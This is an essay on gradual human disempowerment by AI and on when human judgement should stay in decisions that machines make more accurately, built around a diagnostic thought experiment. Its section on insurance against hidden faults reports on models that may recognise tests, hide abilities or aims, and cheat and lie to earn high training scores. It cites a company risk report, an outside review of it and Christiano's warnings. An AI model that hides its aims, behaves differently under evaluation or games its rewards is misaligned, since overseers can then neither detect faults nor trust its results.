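AI reduces institutions' need for human work one task at a time. A firm replaces its reviewers because its rivals have, and a ministry automates its case work because a neighbouring country has cut its costs that way. Each change may be an improvement by the measure managers use. These changes also affect politics. Firms that depend on machines gain money to influence governments, and governments that tax machines depend less on citizens' wages. Citizens who get their news and advice from AI find it harder to notice what is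 happening or organise against it. By the time people want to reverse these changes, they may be unable to. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses the ability to direct its own future.

Owning the machines helps people keep control, but most people own very little, and owners who insist on making decisions themselves must compete with rivals who leave decisions to machines. Voting protects people only while governments respect the result. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer some evidence of this risk, since political scientists have long argued that their governments answer less to their citizens. Norway is the standard exception, and its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. So losing control probably isn't inevitable, but avoiding it may depend on institutions that people build before they lose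 their leverage.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is questionable if the disruption is as severe as they describe. Unemployed voters might demand a halt, and an economy in crisis might stop building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that their argument requires only enough steady improvement for people to cost more than AI in most tasks. Still, the evidence from software suggests that the later steps take longer than the early ones, which gives people more time to react.

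*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a scenario in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford basic needs. Firms would lose sales to these people, but in principle they could go on selling to one another, to governments and to their owners. It is hard to believe this would happen without a violent political reaction, though the reaction might fail.

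AI might strengthen people's influence. A citizen with a good AI adviser could challenge an official decision that only a lawyer could have challenged before, provided the adviser serves the citizen and the citizen can tell whether it does.

Rules can also remove the advantage a firm gains by dropping people before its rivals do. If every firm must have an engineer review its designs, a firm that employs one no longer loses business to rivals that don't, and the cost of the delay passes to customers. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation and international coordination. Such rules are hardest to agree on when rivals answer to no common authority, and armies are the clearest case. The EU's oversight duties already exclude military AI.

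## Whether human judgement should be kept where machines do better

Rules can keep people in jobs that competition would remove, but they may also keep them where they do harm. Suppose a diagnostic system gives the right yes-or-no answer for 990 of 1,000 patients, and the doctors who check it override it 30 times, fixing five of its errors and turning 25 right answers into wrong ones. The number of wrong answers then rises from 10 to 30. Overrides have lowered accuracy in experiments, though the systems tested were much weaker than this one.

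A patient may surely insist on a doctor for herself, because competent adults may refuse even treatment that would help them, and accepting a slightly less accurate diagnosis is a milder choice. Her claim is weaker if the disease is infectious, if she is deciding for her child, or if the doctor would otherwise be seeing somebody sicker. A doctor has a much weaker claim to insist on being involved, because the doctor's mistakes harm patients. A hospital or government that insists on doctors for everybody accepts 20 extra wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, so it needs a reason those patients could accept. A patient who prefers the system alone should be able to refuse the doctor, unless the doctor's presence also protects other people.

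All this assumes that every error is equally bad. If the system's ten errors were missed cancers and most of the doctors' extra errors were needless biopsies, some patients would reasonably prefer 97%. People also have reasons to want the doctor there even if the errors are equally bad.

### Insurance against hidden faults

The argument from insurance needs four premises:

1. An AI may have faults or aims that no test has found.
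2. Some of them could do great harm.
3. A person who takes part in the work would notice and could stop it.
4. The harm this prevents outweighs the mistakes the person adds.

There is decent evidence that tests of AI models can miss problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic concludes that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

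On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

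The review supports the claim that something could be hidden, but it is not evidence that anything is. If the estimate is low mainly because a model can't do much harm, people become less safe as the model improves, even while its answers get more accurate. The review also concerns general-purpose models that can act on computers, whereas a program that only labels scans may have hidden faults but is unlikely to have hidden aims.

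Experts and commentators disagree about whether even the general models have aims of their own. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano helped to invent one of the standard training methods, so the worry is informed. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. But it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and the insurance argument depends only on that point.

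The weak premise is that a person would notice when the system goes wrong. The doctors in the example are wrong in 25 of their 30 overrides, so they can't reliably tell when it has made a mistake. Suppose the hospital sees 10,000 patients a year, so the doctors add 200 wrong diagnoses in a normal year. Suppose also that a hidden fault would make the system wrong in 40% of cases for a whole year, and that the doctors would halve the resulting 4,000 errors. On average, they would then prevent more errors than they add if the chance of such a fault were above about one in eleven each year. But the hospital could find the fault much more easily by comparing 30 of the system's answers with later test results, since about 12 would be wrong if the fault were present and probably none otherwise.

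Doctors are better at catching errors that are obvious to a person, like Meehl's broken-leg cases. A hospital that let them override the machine only in such cases would keep some of the protection and avoid most of the 25 mistakes.

### Choices that only people may make

A judge who sends somebody to prison uses power over them, and many people think that being accurate isn't enough to justify this. They think the judge must also hold an office that the community has created and must answer to that community. A machine can't hold such an office, so on this view it can't legitimately sentence anyone, however accurate it is.

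Pope Leo XIV took a similar position in an address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* reports his view that people must never delegate some decisions, and that those affecting life, freedom and the use of force need "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". According to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*, his examples were putting a person on a target list or in a border-control database, where a human being risks becoming a mere piece of information. His wording leaves some doubt about whether people must make these decisions themselves, because a person can oversee a decision that a machine has made.

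The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued, roughly, that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have than they would by deciding for themselves. By that standard, the more accurate system has the better claim to authority. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, objects that being right does not make an expert anyone's boss. Raz allowed an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, so the two views may be closer in practice than they sound.

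Governments already use fixed formulas to calculate pensions, and few people think a pension illegitimate because no official weighed up each case. A parliament could likewise vote to adopt an automated sentencing system, and people would keep the authority to approve or withdraw it without deciding each case. Defenders of human judges can reply that no parliament foresees every exception, and that a convicted person should be able to plead with someone who can show mercy. This reply is convincing for prison and lethal force, but much less so for pensions.

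The patient usually decides what to do about a diagnosis, so the authority in the thought experiment belongs to her. She may choose between the doctor and the system, but the argument doesn't justify letting the doctor overrule the system on her behalf. The argument would apply to the doctor if the state could detain a psychiatric patient on the basis of the diagnosis.

### Somebody to answer for the outcome

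People harmed by a decision deserve an explanation and a remedy. A machine can't pay compensation with its own money or feel ashamed, so a person has to answer for what it does. Because it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they had no part in, some people conclude that a person should take part in every decision. Leo's related objection to legal personhood for AI is that it would leave victims facing "a faceless entity".

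It doesn't follow that a person must judge each case. A hospital answers for a contaminated drug even if none of its staff chose to contaminate it. Leo himself places responsibility with the people who create the machines. In Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*, he asks for shared standards, independent oversight and ways to challenge decisions and repair harm. Institutions can provide all of these without a person in each case. Adding a person who has no real control would only create a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

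Still, someone with a wrong diagnosis may reasonably want to talk to a person who looked at their case. A doctor can explain the system's answer, listen to the patient and order another test without having the power to overrule the system. The 25 patients for whom doctors overturned the system's right answer also deserve an explanation of why the hospital let anybody overrule a better system.

### Proofs that nobody understands

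In some work, a correct answer that nobody understands gives people only part of what they want. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned this into a dispute. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that convincing people a theorem was true used to mean explaining why it was true, because only someone who followed a proof could check it. Lean, the proof checker, can verify a proof that nobody has followed.

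De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, so that a trained reader can, at least in principle, check one and believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They want the definition of a proof to include giving people insight, which the AI's code hasn't done. In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng similarly compares the result to a helicopter landing on top of Everest, a triumph of engineering but not of mountaineering.

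This is partly a disagreement about the word "proof". Both sides can agree that the theorem is true and that nobody yet understands why. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians routinely trust one another outside their own specialities. The difference is that somebody in the other speciality normally understands the argument.

The more interesting disagreement is about how much the bare result is worth. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* notes that a large body of mathematics depended on the hypothesis being true. Those results now hold unconditionally, which is a gain. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. The result made them certain of something they already expected, when they had hoped to learn something new.

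An answer without an explanation is worth more when it is surprising. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is a century-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed. Mathematicians can easily verify the counterexample by hand, so they could see that the conjecture was wrong even before they could explain how anyone might have thought of the counterexample.

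Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls a thought experiment published in 1999 by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If proofs only established truth, this machine would make them unnecessary. But mathematicians often look for a second proof of a theorem they already know, because it may supply a method that works elsewhere or connect two fields. The four colour theorem raised the same issue in 1976, when a computer checked more cases than any person realistically could.

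So understanding has a value of its own, at least in mathematics. That gives people a reason to study the machine's proof, but not obviously a reason to have found it without the machine. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted by Hindustan Times, said he was in awe and eager to understand the proof.

Weinreich replies that people come to understand an argument by working it out and writing it up. If machines also write the explanations, people become messengers, like a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, without understanding either game. He points out that Terence Tao disclosed that his published explanation of the Jacobian counterexample was a report of AI-generated thoughts. The experiments on learning with AI give Weinreich's reply some support, but it goes too far,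 because mathematicians have always learned a great deal from proofs that other people wrote.

The argument is weaker in medicine, because patients mainly want to get well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. Understanding does help doctors predict when a drug or diagnostic system will fail, but then it is valuable as insurance.

### Judgement as part of a good life

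John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only through use, and that people use them when they make choices. If exercising judgement on things that matter is part of living well, and people who hand their decisions to machines exercise it less, they lose something even when the machines decide better. They would have reason to keep making some decisions themselves, even if they decide less accurately.

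Weinreich, following William Thurston, holds that doing mathematics is an end in itself, much as an athlete's job is more to play well than to win. He opposes all use of AI in research and wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid it. He also proposes that journals let anyone become a recognised "co-owner" of a paper, even years after publication, by showing that they understand it as well as an author does.

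The obvious objection is that patients shouldn't suffer for their doctor's personal growth. A defender could answer that judgement needs real stakes, and that someone who only practises on exercises never learns to carry responsibility. But most people have plenty of serious choices whose consequences fall mainly on themselves. The argument for keeping human judgement as a means of growth is strongest for those choices and in mathematics, where a slower proof rarely hurts anyone. In the hospital, it supports the patient's judgement more than the doctor's, because the patient has to decide how to live with her illness.

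People may not need protection to go on using their minds. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician quoted by The Week, thinks people will no more stop solving problems than stop dancing. Hannah Fry, quoted in the same article, worries about who will pay for university departments if pure mathematics becomes a recreation. Governments might fund it for the same reasons they fund orchestras, but would probably support fewer mathematicians than now.

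### The case against the doctor

The patients who get the 20 extra wrong diagnoses haven't agreed to them. Their objection is hard to answer if keeping human judgement benefits only the doctors or upholds a general principle about machines. It is easier to answer if the patients benefit too, as they would if the doctors protected everyone from a hidden fault.

Keeping human judgement in these cases also takes up doctors' time. If a doctor spends five minutes on each of 10,000 patients a year, that adds up to about 830 hours, roughly half of a full-time job, and makes the diagnoses worse. In a region short of doctors, those hours could go to people who currently see no doctor.

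Ben Green's objections to oversight laws also apply here, because the doctors' presence can make the system look safer than it is and leave them with the blame when it fails. The Straits Times column on human control of AI ends by warning that the illusion of control can be more dangerous than its clear absence. A hospital that expects doctors to catch mistakes may not install an alarm.

Nielsen cites research that casts doubt on the popular compromise of keeping people only for high-stakes decisions. People trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than identical human ones, and may abandon a better system after one striking failure. They could therefore end up deferring to the machine in routine cases and overriding it where its answer would help most. Someone who keeps people in high-stakes decisions to prevent mistakes can't accept this, though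 it is acceptable if the reason is who has authority over those decisions.

The case against the doctor relies heavily on the 99% accuracy figure, which was measured on past patients, perhaps at other hospitals. If the system hasn't been tested on patients like the current ones, nobody knows whether the doctors are lowering its accuracy or raising it. The case is also mostly against letting doctors override the system, and it gives little reason to keep them out of the room.

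### Three ways to divide the work

People could keep a role in at least three ways.

| Settlement | In the diagnostic example | Main arguments for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People take part in every case | A doctor examines each patient and can override the system | Authority, where the state uses force or takes away liberty, and self-development |
| People set the aims and audit samples | The system diagnoses alone. Doctors and patients choose the balance between missed disease and false alarms, and doctors re-examine some cases | Insurance, responsibility, and authority in routine decisions |
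| People decide only questions of value | The system diagnoses and checks itself, and the patient chooses a treatment | The patient's own authority, and the harm and cost of human checking |

The argument from understanding is a reason for somebody to study what the machine produced. Auditors or mathematicians can do that afterwards, so the argument doesn't favour any of the three.

Doctors who are less accurate than the system can still audit it, because an auditor has evidence that nobody had when the system answered, such as a biopsy result or the patient's health a year later. In a random sample of 500 cases out of 10,000, an auditor should find about five errors if the system is still right 99% of the time and about 15 if its accuracy has fallen to 97%. If models can recognise tests, it is safer to draw the sample from real cases after the system has answered.

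Audits have two serious limits. If a fault harms one patient in 10,000 each year, a sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including that patient. Some decisions also never produce a result to check against. No later test can show whether a prison sentence was just, so an auditor could only compare one opinion with another. That is a further reason to keep a person involved in such decisions, provided that person has the time and information to judge.

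Leaving people with only questions of value is appealing. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* calls for rewarding mathematicians less for the number of results and more for deciding which questions and answers matter. Nielsen distinguishes agency, such as deciding which video to make, from judgement, such as deciding how to make it. He thinks the value of human judgement in this narrow sense is falling fast, while agency remains essential for now. Both views assume that people can choose the ends and leave the means to machines.

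Leaving the judgement to machines works when people can state everything they want in advance, as they can in chess. It worked less well for the Riemann hypothesis. The stated goal was a proof, and the machine produced one that would fill about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Many mathematicians then realised how much they had also wanted an explanation. The philosopher John Dewey argued that people revise their goals as they learn what achieving them involves. For example, a patient who says she wants to live as long as possible may change her mind on learning that it would take a year of painful treatment.

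Technical settings can also contain value judgements that are easy to miss. A system that allocates scarce organs by expected years of life gained will tend to put old people at the back of the queue, and to an engineer this may look like a sensible way to measure benefit. Somebody has to notice that it's a moral choice before anyone can debate it. If only the machine has access to the details, it effectively determines which moral questions people get to consider.

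So people who want to decide only questions of value still have to audit a sample of ordinary cases. The best default for the diagnostic system is therefore for people to set its aims and audit its results. The hospital could still offer a doctor's verdict to any patient who asks for one, as long as it tells her that patients who let the doctor overrule the system get a wrong diagnosis three times as often.
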